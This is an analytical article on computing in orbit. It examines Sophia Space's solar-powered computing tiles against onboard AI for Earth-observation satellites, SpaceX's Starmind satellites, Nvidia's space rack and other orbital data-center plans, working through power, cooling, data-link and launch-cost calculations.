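| Each ship's position and a 20-kilobyte picture of it | 0.2 GB | 1.6 seconds |
| Each ship's position, time and heading | about 0.001 GB | under 0.01 seconds |

If a satellite sends only detections and its AI model misses 5 percent of the ships, the operator has no pictures in which to find them later. The operator also cannot search last month's images for something the model was not looking for. Many operators would probably send the detections first and the most useful pictures afterward.

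Onboard processing also does not shorten the wait for a ground station. Passes over one mid-latitude station tend to come in two clusters, so a satellite that spots a fire just after the last pass of a cluster may wait eight hours or more to report it, whether it sends a picture or a line of text. But a line of text, unlike a terabyte of pictures, is small enough to send instead through a satellite messaging network of the kind that serves handheld phones and trackers.

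### Do satellites throw most of their data away?

DeMillo told Payload that satellites discard most of the data they collect. The example is consistent with this, as its satellite would lose 62 percent of its data with one ground station.

The remark is not true of satellites in general. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land every few days and send down well over a terabyte a day, which the European Union gives away. The mission's designers provided enough ground stations, and a laser relay, to carry that much data. Commercial operators often avoid the problem by turning the camera on only over places customers want to see. The pictures they forgo this way are hard to count, and a better computer would let the satellite take them only if it also had enough power and storage.

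DeMillo gave no figure and named no satellite. "Most" is plausible for a sensor that runs all the time on a satellite with few ground stations, but it is probably an exaggeration for the industry as a whole. It would be fairer to say that operators pay to transmit many images of clouds.

### AI that already works in orbit

Modern AI chips in orbit were first used to detect clouds. ESA's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, discarded pictures that were mostly cloud, which its developers estimated saved about 30 percent of bandwidth. That would cut the 13 passes in the example to about nine.

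In July 2025, JPL tested a more ambitious method on CogniSAT-6, a satellite about the size of a briefcase. The satellite tilted forward to look about 500 km ahead, an AI model found the clouds, and the satellite tilted back to photograph only clear ground. The sequence took 60 to 90 seconds. A satellite at that height covers 500 km in about 67 seconds, which leaves too little time for someone on the ground to choose the target. This is a stronger reason to put a computer in orbit than saving bandwidth, because a faster radio would not help a satellite that is out of reach of a ground station.

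People outside the industry hear most about wildfire detection. Lapointe (2026) reported in *These Fire-Spotting Satellites Could Find Wildfires Before They Become Disasters* that Muon Space had launched the first three operational satellites of FireSat, a constellation built to spot and track fires. By the end of June, fires had burned more than 3 million acres in the United States, 57 percent above the ten-year average. FireSat is good evidence that somebody will fund faster fire detection, but weaker evidence that it requires onboard computing, since an operator with enough ground stations can send the images down and look for fires on the ground.

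Researchers at West Virginia University are testing a system in which satellites would detect a fire and reposition themselves to give crews more frequent data, according to FireRescue1's *AI-guided satellites could give firefighters a new view of spreading wildfires* (2026). If repositioning means changing orbit, every false alarm would use propellant, so the onboard model would have to be more accurate than one that only sends alerts.

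Two decades ago, NASA's Earth Observing-1 was already running software that picked out eruptions and floods in its own images. Some of the coverage makes this ability sound newer than it is. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes a satellite that recognizes what it photographs, which can be a "first" only in some narrow sense.

The 30 percent from Φ-sat-1 and the 90 seconds from JPL's test show that onboard AI does something useful, but neither figure measures how much sooner an alert reaches a fire chief or a coast guard than it would by the ordinary route.

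These jobs also need little computing. A terabyte a day averages 11.6 megabytes a second, or about 14 black-and-white squares of 640 by 640 pixels. One AGX Orin can run a common object-detection model on well over a hundred such squares a second. A tile with four Orins would be mostly idle if it served one such camera. To keep it busy, a customer would need several sensors, a sensor that collects far more than a terabyte a day, or much heavier models.

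### Three uses and one measure

Turyshev sorts orbital computing into three regimes according to what the computer gains by being in orbit.

| | Processing for space sensors | Computing inside relay networks | General computing for users on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical jobs | Cloud screening, picking out areas of interest, navigation | Routing, caching, detecting anomalies and attacks | Large simulations, offline rendering |
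| What orbit adds | Less data to send down, or action before the next contact | A satellite, links and staff that another service already pays for | Little, apart from sunlight |
| What it has to beat | Sending down the raw data | The extra load it puts on the network | Data centers on the ground |

To compare jobs, he uses a measure he calls communication intensity:

communication intensity = data exchanged with the ground / energy used for computing

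He gives it in bits per joule, though gigabytes per kilowatt-hour is easier to picture. A job with a low value does a lot of computing for each gigabyte that crosses between space and Earth. The amount of data a satellite's links can carry on average and the power its computers use set an upper limit on this value. A job above the limit won't suit that satellite, however cheap the satellite is.

A tile computing at 240 W around the clock would use about 5.8 kWh a day. With the 1-gigabit radio and five passes a day, the satellite could send down at most 65 GB per kWh of computing. Sending the whole terabyte would require 174 GB per kWh, which is over that limit. Reporting 10,000 ships with a small picture of each would require 0.03 GB per kWh, about one five-thousandth as much, and leave the link almost unused.

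The limit on data exchanged per kWh falls as a satellite's computing power grows, if its link stays the same. Turyshev considers a satellite with a 200-gigabit laser link and four ground stations, each under clear skies half the time. It could exchange at most 14.8 GB per kWh with 1 megawatt of computing, and 1.48 GB per kWh with 10 megawatts.

He considers processing for space sensors the strongest early use because it directly reduces the data sent over the link. If the computer cuts the data by a factor of ten, the job's communication intensity also falls by a factor of ten. The operator can judge the computer by what it adds to the mission for its weight and power, without comparing its cost to that of a server on the ground. He ranks computing inside a relay network second, because the relay business already pays for most of the satellite. General computing has neither advantage, so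 it has to match the cost of computing on the ground as well as work within the link's limits.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds the strongest near-term case in AI training and large simulations, which run in batches and can tolerate delay. Turyshev agrees that the link can handle such jobs. But a job that tolerates delay can also run in a remote data center on Earth, wherever power is cheap, so its tolerance for delay is little reason to put it in orbit. This makes Turyshev's ranking more convincing for the next few years.

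The 2027 flight belongs in his first category, since the tile will process data from sensors on the same satellite. The software trial on Kepler's satellites is closer to the second.

### Who might pay

In its June announcement, Sophia Space (2026) named national defense, disaster management, Earth observation and commercial operations as markets. Its profile at the Commercial Space Federation also lists commercial space stations and the tracking of objects in orbit.

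Predictive maintenance for mines fits the technology less well than some other proposed uses. Armada, which makes portable data centers for remote sites, agreed to combine them with TILEs, and EdgeIR's *Armada and Sophia Space launch earth-to-orbit edge AI platform* lists mine maintenance among the uses. A mine's sensors are on the ground, so sending their data to a TILE would add a trip through the bottleneck between ground and orbit. One of Armada's own computers could process the data on site.

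There is little public evidence of paying customers. The unnamed customers DeMillo mentioned to Via Satellite will run tests on the 2027 flight, but those tests are not orders for tiles. In October, Sophia Space (2026) announced a cooperative research and development agreement with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on weather modeling in space. Under such agreements, a US federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so this one shows interest but brings in no sales.

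In September, Sophia Space announced a $300 million financing framework with SLI, a company that leases aerospace equipment. That is $30 million for each of the ten planned satellites. A lessor normally expects to recover its money from the revenue the equipment earns, so SLI presumably expects customers, but the framework isn't evidence that Sophia Space has any yet.

The evidence for the market as a whole is better. Jewett (2026) reported in *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation* that the two companies and their partners are investing $1 billion in AI satellites to serve France, the rest of Europe and the United Arab Emirates. That is almost 50 times the equity Sophia Space had raised by June. Anduril has already had data processed in orbit on an Apex satellite. But neither example involved a TILE, which suggests that buyers can get onboard computing without one.

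### The case against a separate tile

A satellite maker that wants a Jetson can buy one. Planet's Pelican satellites already carry Nvidia GPUs, according to ERP Today's *AI’s Data Center Crunch Sends Compute Ambitions into Orbit*. The startup Aethero flew a computer designed around the Jetson Orin, then put an upgraded version in a 4U CubeSat, the Zephyr Project reports. At roughly 10 by 10 by 40 cm, the whole CubeSat is far smaller than one tile. Nvidia markets its Jetson and IGX Thor computers for use on satellites.

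An internal computer doesn't need an arm, a second set of solar cells or separate pointing. A single Orin could handle the camera in the example, so an internal computer is the simpler choice there.

Better links weaken the case for any onboard computer. Laser downlinks have reached 100 gigabits per second in demonstrations. Turyshev estimates that one such link would average 7 gigabits per second with a single ground station and 13 with four, after allowing for clouds and lost time. Those averages assume that the satellite can see a station 20 percent of the time. With five ten-minute passes a day, it would see one only 3.5 percent of the time, and the single-station average would fall to about 1.2 gigabits per second. That is still 13 terabytes a day, far more than the camera collects.

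Relay satellites also shorten the wait. Over Kepler's 2.5-gigabit-per-second links, a satellite could send a terabyte in 53 minutes, even with no ground station in view. Kepler also sells computing on the same network. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) describes this service as "cloud-like processing directly in space." A customer with a compatible laser terminal could rent a processor there instead of owning one.

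A relay operator still has to bring the data to the ground and will charge for it, so Turyshev concludes that buying relay service shifts the cost without removing the bottleneck. A relay also can't help a military satellite whose links an enemy is jamming.

### Sophia Space's answer

Alkalai told GeekWire that "we're going where the data is," but a Jetson inside the satellite would be just as close to the data. The company's better argument is about power. A tile is "non-parasitic," according to Payload, so it takes no electricity from its host and has its own radiator. Four AGX Orins at full power need 240 W, more than the 175 W that Apex's small Aries bus supplies to its whole payload. An Aries customer who wanted that much computing would have to add solar cells and a radiator anyway, and a tile provides both in one piece.

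The argument is weaker for the satellite that will carry the 2027 test, because Nova supplies an average of 1 kilowatt, four times what the same four processors need.

Attaching a tile to a camera satellite also makes it harder to keep the tile facing the Sun. The satellite keeps one side toward Earth, so in most orbits it turns relative to the Sun, and a tile on a fixed arm would face the Sun for only part of each revolution. The arm would need a motorized joint, like those that turn ordinary solar arrays, except in a dawn-dusk orbit, where a fixed arm would work. A tile that flies separately doesn't need the joint, but it needs its own propulsion, pointing system and laser terminal, which makes it a small satellite. It could serve several customers at once, but only those whose satellites already carry compatible lasers.

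The best customer for a tile is therefore the operator of a small satellite that needs a couple of hundred watts of computing and has no power to spare. A radar satellite might qualify, since radar produces a lot of data and uses a lot of electricity. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the customers for the 2027 tests operate such satellites.

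## How do other companies plan to run computers in orbit?

Most companies that plan large computers in orbit put the chips close together and carry their heat to a separate radiator. Sophia Space spreads both the chips and the cooling across a panel. Neither approach has flown at the scale of a data center. Several companies plan to launch much larger computers in 2027, the same year as the first TILE.

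### SpaceX's 150-kilowatt satellite

SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink internet satellites, calls its planned computing constellation Starmind and the first satellite design AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists the computers' average power as 120 kW and their peak power as 150 kW. That is roughly what one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips uses on Earth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The satellite will be 70 m across with its solar arrays open.

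Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's arrays will produce 250 W per square meter, so its peak power of 150 kW needs about 600 square meters of arrays. The TILE in the patent application produces 259 W per square meter, which is almost the same, and about 580 tiles would match AI1's peak power.

The two designs differ in their cooling. AI1 pumps liquid through up to 110 square meters of radiators, less than a fifth of the radiator area of 580 tiles. If both faces radiate heat, the radiators would have to run at about 65°C to shed 150 kW. The International Space Station's radiators run much cooler, so Tom's Hardware's comparison with the station, which uses 422 square meters to shed about 70 kW, makes AI1's task look harder than it is. SpaceX plans spare pumping loops and shields against micrometeoroids, which address the main weaknesses of a liquid system.

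SpaceX advertises 70 kW per metric ton, which implies a satellite of about 2.1 tons. In a May letter to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, SpaceX (2026) gave the mass as 3 tons, or 50 kW per ton. Even the lower figure is about twice that of a Sophia Space tile, assuming a tile weighs 10 kg, which the company has not confirmed.

AI1 will send its results by laser to Starlink satellites, which will pass them to the ground. AI1 also has a radio, which SpaceX told the FCC it would use only if the lasers failed.

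Notebookcheck reports that the first prototypes should fly in early 2027. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to make thousands of the satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. The company has experience with more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, but none handles close to 150 kW.

### Nvidia's rack for orbit

On December 1, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that it and SpaceX redesigned for space. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, lets them work as a single computer. The rack takes up a third as much room as the version on Earth and weighs about half a ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). It is unclear whether that weight includes the radiators.

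SpaceX says AI1 can carry any company's chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted NVL72, so SpaceX is starting with Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has not disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy needs. At about 1,800 W each, its 72 Rubins would draw 130 kW, not counting the other processors. That is more than AI1's average of 120 kW, so SpaceX will probably have to run the rack below full speed much of the time.

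Nvidia also promotes its Kyber Galaxy rack for processing data from nearby satellites, the market Sophia Space wants to enter first. The rack weighs half a ton and needs over 100 kW, which is too much for a small camera satellite. The satellite would have to send its pictures to the rack by laser, so Kyber Galaxy competes more directly with Kepler's relay service than with a computer attached to the satellite.

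TechSpot reports that Nvidia plans a launch in 2027 but gives no firm delivery date, and that SpaceX is the only customer it has named. The two companies also expect to produce a reference design that other space firms could use.

### Permission for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30 to launch up to a million data center satellites. Three days later it announced that it was buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026). The FCC approved the application on November 25. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

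Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. Amazon, which is building a Starlink competitor, called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and predicted it would take centuries, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026).

At SpaceX's recent pace, Amazon would be right. Milbank counts 292 Starlink satellites launched in February 2026, and launching a million at that rate would take about 260 years. SpaceX is relying on Starship, its much larger rocket, which was still making test flights in November. If a Starship carries 100 tons, it could launch about 33 AI1 satellites at a time. Launching a million by 2040 would then take about 30,000 flights, or six a day for 14 years, not counting flights to replace satellites that wear out.

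The figure of one million satellites is best read as an upper limit, because the license does not commit SpaceX to launching anywhere near that many. A single satellite meets the 2033 deadline.

The orbits that SpaceX listed in May also don't fully support its claim of continuous sunlight. Its sun-synchronous orbits have room for just under 600,000 satellites, so at least 400,000 of a full million would have to use orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator, where a satellite spends roughly a third of its time in Earth's shadow. A 150 kW array would average about 100 kW in those orbits, before battery losses. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the constellation's total at 120 GW, assuming 120 kW from every satellite. That total is somewhat high unless some satellites carry larger arrays.

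Debris is a more serious open issue. In its May letter, SpaceX provided collision estimates only for orbits below 600 km and promised to provide the rest before launching satellites any higher. At least 800,000 of the million satellites would fly above that height, where dead satellites take much longer to fall out of orbit.

### Starcloud and Google

Starcloud is the only one of these companies to have run a data center GPU in orbit, on the small satellite it launched in 2025. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the satellite also ran AI on radar images. That is edge computing, so Starcloud and Sophia Space have started with similar work.

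Starcloud's larger plans depend on Starship. In October 2025, Johnston described a satellite for 2027 that would weigh about 4 tons and produce at least 100 kW, according to TBPN Digest (2025). In the early 2030s, several such satellites would dock to form data centers that could train large models. Starcloud has applied to the FCC for 88,000 satellites.

The 2027 satellite would have 25 kW of power per ton, about half as much as AI1. It would also need a new kind of radiator, as Johnston acknowledged in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*. Starcloud depends on SpaceX, and Johnston has told investors, "If you don't think Starship's going to work, don't invest in us," according to Michigan Public (2026). SpaceX is now also a direct competitor, so Starcloud could end up buying its launches from the company it most needs to undercut.

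The Project Suncatcher study by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describes a cluster of 81 satellites that would carry Google's TPUs, fly within 1 km of a central point and exchange data by laser. Flying close together lets the satellites exchange data much faster, because a laser beam spreads out as it travels and a nearby receiver catches more of its light. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second in each direction, 320 times the speed of Kepler's links.

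The study favors passive ways of moving heat from the chips to the radiators, so grouping chips together does not always require pumps. Google has not published a power figure for its satellites. In November 2025 it announced plans to launch two prototypes with Planet by early 2027. The prototypes can test the chips and laser links, but not whether 81 satellites can fly safely a few hundred meters apart.

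### Computing nodes, China and a tether

Some companies are building smaller computers, more like those Sophia Space plans to sell. Axiom Space (2025), which is developing a commercial space station, announced two "data center nodes" as part of Kepler's relay constellation. The nodes process data for other satellites and use the same 2.5-gigabit lasers as the rest of the network. Axiom had already tested a small Amazon computer on the International Space Station in 2022. The first two nodes are small for data centers, but Axiom hopes to grow from kilowatts to megawatts.

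The Chinese company ADA Space and research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body computing constellation in May 2025 and plan about 2,800. Each of the 12 can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, about two-thirds of the peak speed of the single TILE that Sophia Space plans to fly in 2027. Lasers connect the satellites at up to 100 gigabits per second.

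Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is planning more than 51,000 satellites under the name Project Sunrise, according to Struhsaker's newsletter *Dystopic*. Unlike Starcloud, the company has its own large rocket, but it does not appear to have published a detailed design for the computers or their cooling.

The University of Pennsylvania design is intermediate between a panel of tiles and a satellite with a central radiator. Bargatin and colleagues propose thousands of 2 kW computers strung along a cable that hangs vertically in orbit. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, and the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the cable stays taut without a rigid frame. Each computer has two round solar panels, set at a slight angle so that the pressure of sunlight turns them back toward the Sun if they drift.

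A chain of 1,000 computers would be about 5 km long and supply 2 MW, and a chain of 10,000 would supply 20 MW. Like tiles, the computers share data over optical fiber but do not share power or cooling. Each has its own pumped water loop, so a leak would disable only that computer. In simulations of repeated micrometeoroid impacts, the chain turned only a few degrees from its ideal position, according to Penn Engineering's *Powering AI From Space, at Scale* (2026). The Penn group hopes to build a small prototype next but has not given a date.

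| | Power | Chips | Cooling | Planned number | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia Space | about 259 W per tile | 4 Jetson Orins | Passive, across the panel | About 2,500 tiles in a data center | One tile in 2027 |
| SpaceX AI1 | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak | 72 Rubins at first | Pumped liquid | Up to 1 million satellites | Prototypes in early 2027 |
| Starcloud | At least 100 kW | Nvidia GPUs | Separate radiator | Up to 88,000 satellites | 100 kW satellite in 2027 |
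| Google | Not published | Google TPUs | Separate radiator, preferably passive | 81 satellites in the example cluster | Two prototypes by early 2027 |
| Penn tether | 2 kW per computer | GPUs | Pumped water in each computer | 1,000 to 10,000 computers per chain | Small prototype, no date |

### Should the chips be together or apart?

The main reason to gather chips is that the largest AI models do not fit on one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1,000 GB if each parameter is stored in one byte. A rack of 72 Rubins has more than 20 times that much memory. The model would fill four tiles, so in practice it would need at least five.

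Engineers can split every layer of a model among many chips, which work on the same token at once. The chips have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 200 times per token for a model with 100 layers. If the chips were on satellites 1 km apart, the travel time of light would add only 0.7 milliseconds per token. At 1,000 km it would add 0.7 seconds, which explains why Google wants its satellites so close together.

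Tiles in a 50 m array are close enough for this, but their connections may be too slow. A Rubin can exchange 3,600 gigabytes per second over NVLink, while the fastest network port built into an AGX Orin carries about 1.25. Sophia Space could add faster network hardware, but that would use some of the tile's power and would still be far slower than NVLink.

Engineers could instead give each chip a few whole layers and pass the results from one chip to the next. This needs much less communication, but only one chip works on a given token at a time. At the Orin's memory speed, reading all 1,000 GB would take about five seconds per token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and at 3 percent the time falls to about 0.15 seconds. That is about as fast as people read, so a handful of tiles might serve one user tolerably well, while a rack could serve many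 users at once.

Much of this disadvantage disappears with small models. Bargatin and colleagues expect each of their computers to run its own copy of a roughly 10 GB model, which would also fit on a single Orin. Thousands of tiles could each answer a separate question without exchanging much data.

Alkalai argues for spreading out the chips mainly because of heat. "You can't simply take a terrestrial data center and move it into space," he said in a statement quoted by Knobbe Martens. Spreading them out also limits the damage from a failure. A cooling fault in a tile disables about 259 W of computing, but one in AI1 could disable 150 kW if the spare loops failed too.

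Kyber Galaxy is close to what Alkalai warns against, although Nvidia and SpaceX have changed the rack's packaging and cooling. The AI1 prototypes will test his argument as well as SpaceX's design. If a prototype can run at 120 kW for months, his claim that central cooling becomes "almost impossible" would apply only to larger satellites. SpaceX may never need larger satellites, because it plans to add computing power by launching more of the same size.

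### Would SpaceX sell computing to others?

DeMillo expects SpaceX to use its orbital computers mostly for its own needs, which would leave room for Sophia Space to serve everyone else. SpaceX does need computing power itself, because it now trains the Grok models that xAI developed. But in its filing to go public, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it would also provide "select compute capacity to third-party customers."

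SpaceX already rents out computers on the ground. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to about 325,000 GPUs, and Google later agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). Together the contracts could bring in $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Both customers compete with Grok, so SpaceX evidently will rent computers even to its rivals.

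There is less evidence that customers will buy computing in orbit. SpaceX said that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of orbital computing with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). That is not an order, and one gigawatt would take more than 8,000 AI1s. Still, DeMillo's prediction looks doubtful for large AI workloads, because SpaceX has a reason to sell orbital computing for them and already has customers who rent from it.

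He may be right about the smaller market that Sophia Space is entering first. SpaceX has not announced a computer that another company could attach to its own satellite, and a company that needs only a few hundred watts of computing for its camera satellite does not need a 150 kW rack. But if SpaceX rented out small shares of a rack over its laser network, that company might not need to buy a computer.

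## Could tiles grow into a data center, and would it pay?

Sophia Space could probably build a satellite with a few dozen tiles soon after a successful test flight. A data center of 2,500 tiles is much harder to justify. It would probably fall short of the 1 megawatt the company describes. At today's prices, launching it would cost several times as much as housing and powering the same computers on the ground.

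### From one tile to 2,500

Aerospace America lists three products that Sophia Space plans to offer. The smallest is a single tile or a small rack of tiles that a customer mounts on a satellite or space station. The next is a cluster of about 40 tiles that orbits near the customer's satellite. The largest is the full data center. In the table, each tile is assumed to weigh 10 kg and run four AGX Orins at 60 W each.

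| | Tiles | Processors | Computing power | Weight of the tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tile | 1 | 4 | 240 W | 10 kg |
| Cluster | 40 | 160 | 9.6 kW | 400 kg |
| Full data center | 2,500 | 10,000 | 600 kW | 25 tons |

The data center would be more than 60 times the size of the cluster, so nearly all the growth would come in the last step. Even at that size, it would be only about as fast as two of Nvidia's Rubin racks, whose GPUs would draw less than half as much power.

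The patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers*, describes a data center made of 100 modules of 1 megawatt each, spaced about 1 km apart along the same orbit. An operator could expand it from 100 to 150 megawatts by adding 50 modules.

Sales are due to start in 2028, and four to six trial satellites are planned for 2029 and 2030. If each satellite is a cluster of 40 tiles, together they will have 160 to 240 tiles, less than a tenth of the number in one data center.

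DeMillo told GeekWire that having customers pay for launches would let Sophia Space reach the data center stage with less capital than its competitors. That makes sense while it sells tiles to satellite operators. But Aerospace America reported that Sophia Space itself would launch, maintain and replace the full data center, so the company would have to start paying for launches when the total bill was largest.

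The customers would change too. DeMillo told Payload he has in mind "generic data centers" with colocation and managed hosting. In colocation, customers put their own machines in someone else's building. In orbit, they would have to choose the machines before launch and could never upgrade them.

### A lease for ten satellites

Sophia Space's $300 million framework with SLI for ten satellites is worth almost 14 times the equity Sophia says it has raised. In *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*, Boyle (2026) calls the arrangement an "unusual plan" based on a long-term operating lease.

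In an operating lease, the leasing company buys and owns the equipment, and the user pays rent. The user avoids a large upfront payment, and the leasing company bears the risk that the equipment will be worth little when the lease ends. That risk is considerable for a satellite full of computers, because the chips age quickly and nobody can bring them back to sell.

In an earlier deal using this model, SLI (2025) agreed to buy two communications satellites from the manufacturer AscendArc, which can then offer operators a lease instead of requiring them to buy. SLI could lease Sophia Space's satellites either back to the company, which would sell computing time on them, or directly to the company's customers. In the first case, Sophia Space would owe rent even if it had few customers.

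The announcement's wording suggests that SLI has not yet committed to buying anything. A framework normally sets out the main terms, and the parties sign binding contracts later, often after the supplier meets certain conditions. The AscendArc deal was at a similar stage when SLI announced it as "heads of agreement," an outline that usually does not oblige either side to complete the sale. By contrast, ReOrbit, a Finnish satellite maker, has signed a €150 million contract with SLI for small communications satellites. A leasing company would have good reason to wait for the results of the 2027 flight before signing a similar contract with Sophia Space.

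Ten satellites are also more than the four to six that Alkalai described in July. The simplest explanation is that the trial satellites will be the first of the ten and the rest will follow in the 2030s. Sophia Space may instead have enlarged the trial because it expects more money.

At $30 million each, these satellites cannot be full data centers, because launching 25 tons of tiles would cost $85 million at the Falcon 9 price Turyshev uses, about $3,400 per kg. Each satellite could be a cluster of 40 tiles, like the one in a company illustration that GeekWire published in February. The ten satellites would then have 96 kW of computing in total, at about $3.1 million per kilowatt.

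If SLI wanted its money back over six years with a 10 percent annual return, and expected the satellites to be worthless afterward, it would have to charge about $6.9 million a year in rent for each satellite. Each of a satellite's 160 Orins would then have to earn about $4.90 an hour, working around the clock. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX works out to about $5.30 an hour for each GPU on the ground, and those GPUs are far more powerful than Orins. The Orins could earn $4.90 an hour only from customers who need the processing done in orbit.

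### Would 2,500 tiles produce a megawatt?

DeMillo told Payload that 2,500 tiles would provide 1 megawatt, or 400 W per tile. Figures from the patent application and Turyshev both imply that the same power would require a larger area.

| | Solar area for 1 MW | Power per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| DeMillo's array | 2,500 m² | 400 W |
| Patent application's module | 3,600 m² | 278 W |
| Turyshev's reference design | 5,640 m² | 177 W |

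In the patent application's 60 m module, a 10 m by 10 m square in the middle holds the spacecraft bus, the solar cells that power it, and the main network switches. That leaves 3,500 square meters for tiles. At 259 W per square meter, they would produce 907 kW, which is close to the "approximately 1 MW" in the application.

Turyshev starts from the other end. His megawatt is the power that reaches the computers in the satellite's last year of service, so the new solar array has to produce considerably more:

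new solar power = computing power × overhead × shadow allowance / (wiring efficiency × share of output left at the end)

Overhead covers pointing, communications and losses near the chips. Suppose it adds 15 percent, and the satellite is in sunlight 98 percent of the time, which adds another 2 percent for recharging batteries. Values from the middle of Turyshev's ranges are 92 percent for the wiring and 85 percent for the output left after years of radiation and heat. Then:

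1 MW × 1.15 × 1.02 / (0.92 × 0.85) = 1.5 MW

Dividing 1.5 megawatts by 5,640 square meters gives 266 W per square meter, almost the same as in the patent application. So the two sources roughly agree on how much power a new panel produces, and differ mainly in what they count as a megawatt.

The same explanation doesn't work for DeMillo's figure, which is too high even if he counts everything the cells produce when new. With gallium arsenide cells at a tile's temperature, 2,500 new tiles would produce about 918 kW. At the patent application's 259 W per tile, they would produce 648 kW. He may have used the cells' efficiency at a lower temperature.

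A full megawatt of computing would take about 4,100 tiles with the better cells, or 5,800 with the cells in the patent application, based on Turyshev's accounting and the losses above. But Turyshev's design also needs 2,500 square meters of separate radiators, which the tile array doesn't need.

### Unfolding and steering a large array

A 2,500-square-meter array would have about the same area as the eight original solar wings of the International Space Station. Space shuttle crews delivered and installed those wings on four flights between 2000 and 2009. Sophia Space wants to launch its array, with a computer in every panel, on one rocket and have it open by itself.

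DeMillo says the folded array should fit inside the nose of a Falcon 9, and it probably would. The space is about 4.6 m wide, which leaves room for nine tiles in each layer, and 278 layers of tiles 1 cm thick would make a stack only 2.8 m high. The stack would still fit if hinges and padding doubled its height. Weight is the bigger problem. SpaceX says a Falcon 9 that it does not recover can carry at most 22.8 tons to a low orbit. Even without a bus, the tiles would have to weigh less than about 9 kg each, and less still for an orbit at 600 km.

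On September 30, Sophia Space (2026) announced a partnership with Redwire, an American space company, to advance orbital data center infrastructure. Redwire is a sensible choice because it makes solar arrays that unroll in space, including the newer ones on the space station. The patent application names MegaROSA, a large roll-out array, as a type of structure that might suit its modules. In 2021, Redwire bought the company that developed MegaROSA. But a stiff tile 1 cm thick can't be rolled up like a thin solar blanket. Redwire would have to adapt its technology for folding panels, or Sophia Space would have to build the flexible tiles that the application describes.

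Joining 2,500 tiles into one sheet takes at least 2,499 joints. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one will. The array might still work with one corner folded, but the tiles there would lose sunlight or heat one another.

Keeping the array facing the Sun seems to require far more turning force than the patent application estimates. The application puts the force the module needs at only 0.00124 newton-meters, which one small electric thruster could supply by firing for about 18 minutes a day. But over the year, the Sun's direction moves up to about 31 degrees from the perpendicular to a dawn-dusk orbit, so the array has to tilt out of its orbital plane to follow it. Earth's gravity then pulls unevenly on the array's two sides. By the standard formula, holding a 25-ton array steady at 600 km, if it is 50 m across and tilted 20 degrees, takes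 an average of about 3 newton-meters, which is 30 times what the application's thruster can supply even when firing continuously.

An operator could avoid most of this by keeping the array in the plane of its orbit and accepting up to 15 percent less sunlight at the worst time of year. The array would then also move edge-first through the thin air at that height, so drag would hardly affect it. In an orbit that crosses the middle of the day side, a Sun-facing array would meet the air broadside twice per orbit. Its average drag at 600 km would be around 0.01 newtons, a tenth of one thruster's force. At 400 km, where the air is dozens of times denser, the thrusters might not be able to offset the drag.

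The patent application proposes an altitude of 800 km, partly to reduce drag. Debris is close to its densest at about that height, although the application describes congestion there as low, which is true of working satellites. In 2009 a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided at 789 km and produced thousands of fragments. A module that broke up could endanger the 99 others in the string, and a dead module could stay in orbit for decades.

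The tiles also depend on one another more for data than for power. In the patent application, each tile's switches send data to larger switches in the middle of the module, and routers there pass it on to other spacecraft. A fiber from a corner tile to the center of a 50 m array would cross about 50 folds. A failure in the central switches could cut off hundreds of working tiles, so those switches need spares, even though the array can lose a tile without much harm.

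The application's operator replaces old hardware by retiring a whole module. The module flies itself out of the formation, and a new one takes its place. This avoids the need for robots to swap individual tiles, but discards every tile in the module that still works.

Sophia Space could avoid most of the unfolding by launching 62 clusters of 40 tiles instead. Losing one satellite would then remove less than 2 percent of the computing power. But every satellite needs its own propulsion, pointing and communications. At Nova's list price of $6 million, 62 buses would cost $372 million, or about $625,000 for each kilowatt of computing. A large order would lower the price, but probably not enough to compete with data centers on the ground.

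### What a kilogram in orbit may cost

Turyshev reduces the economics of an orbital data center to one condition:

(launch cost per kg + construction cost per kg) × kg per kW + communications + operations ≤ cost per kW on Earth

The right-hand side is the cost of a data center's building, power supply and cooling, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He leaves the computers out of both sides because he assumes they cost about the same in orbit as on the ground.

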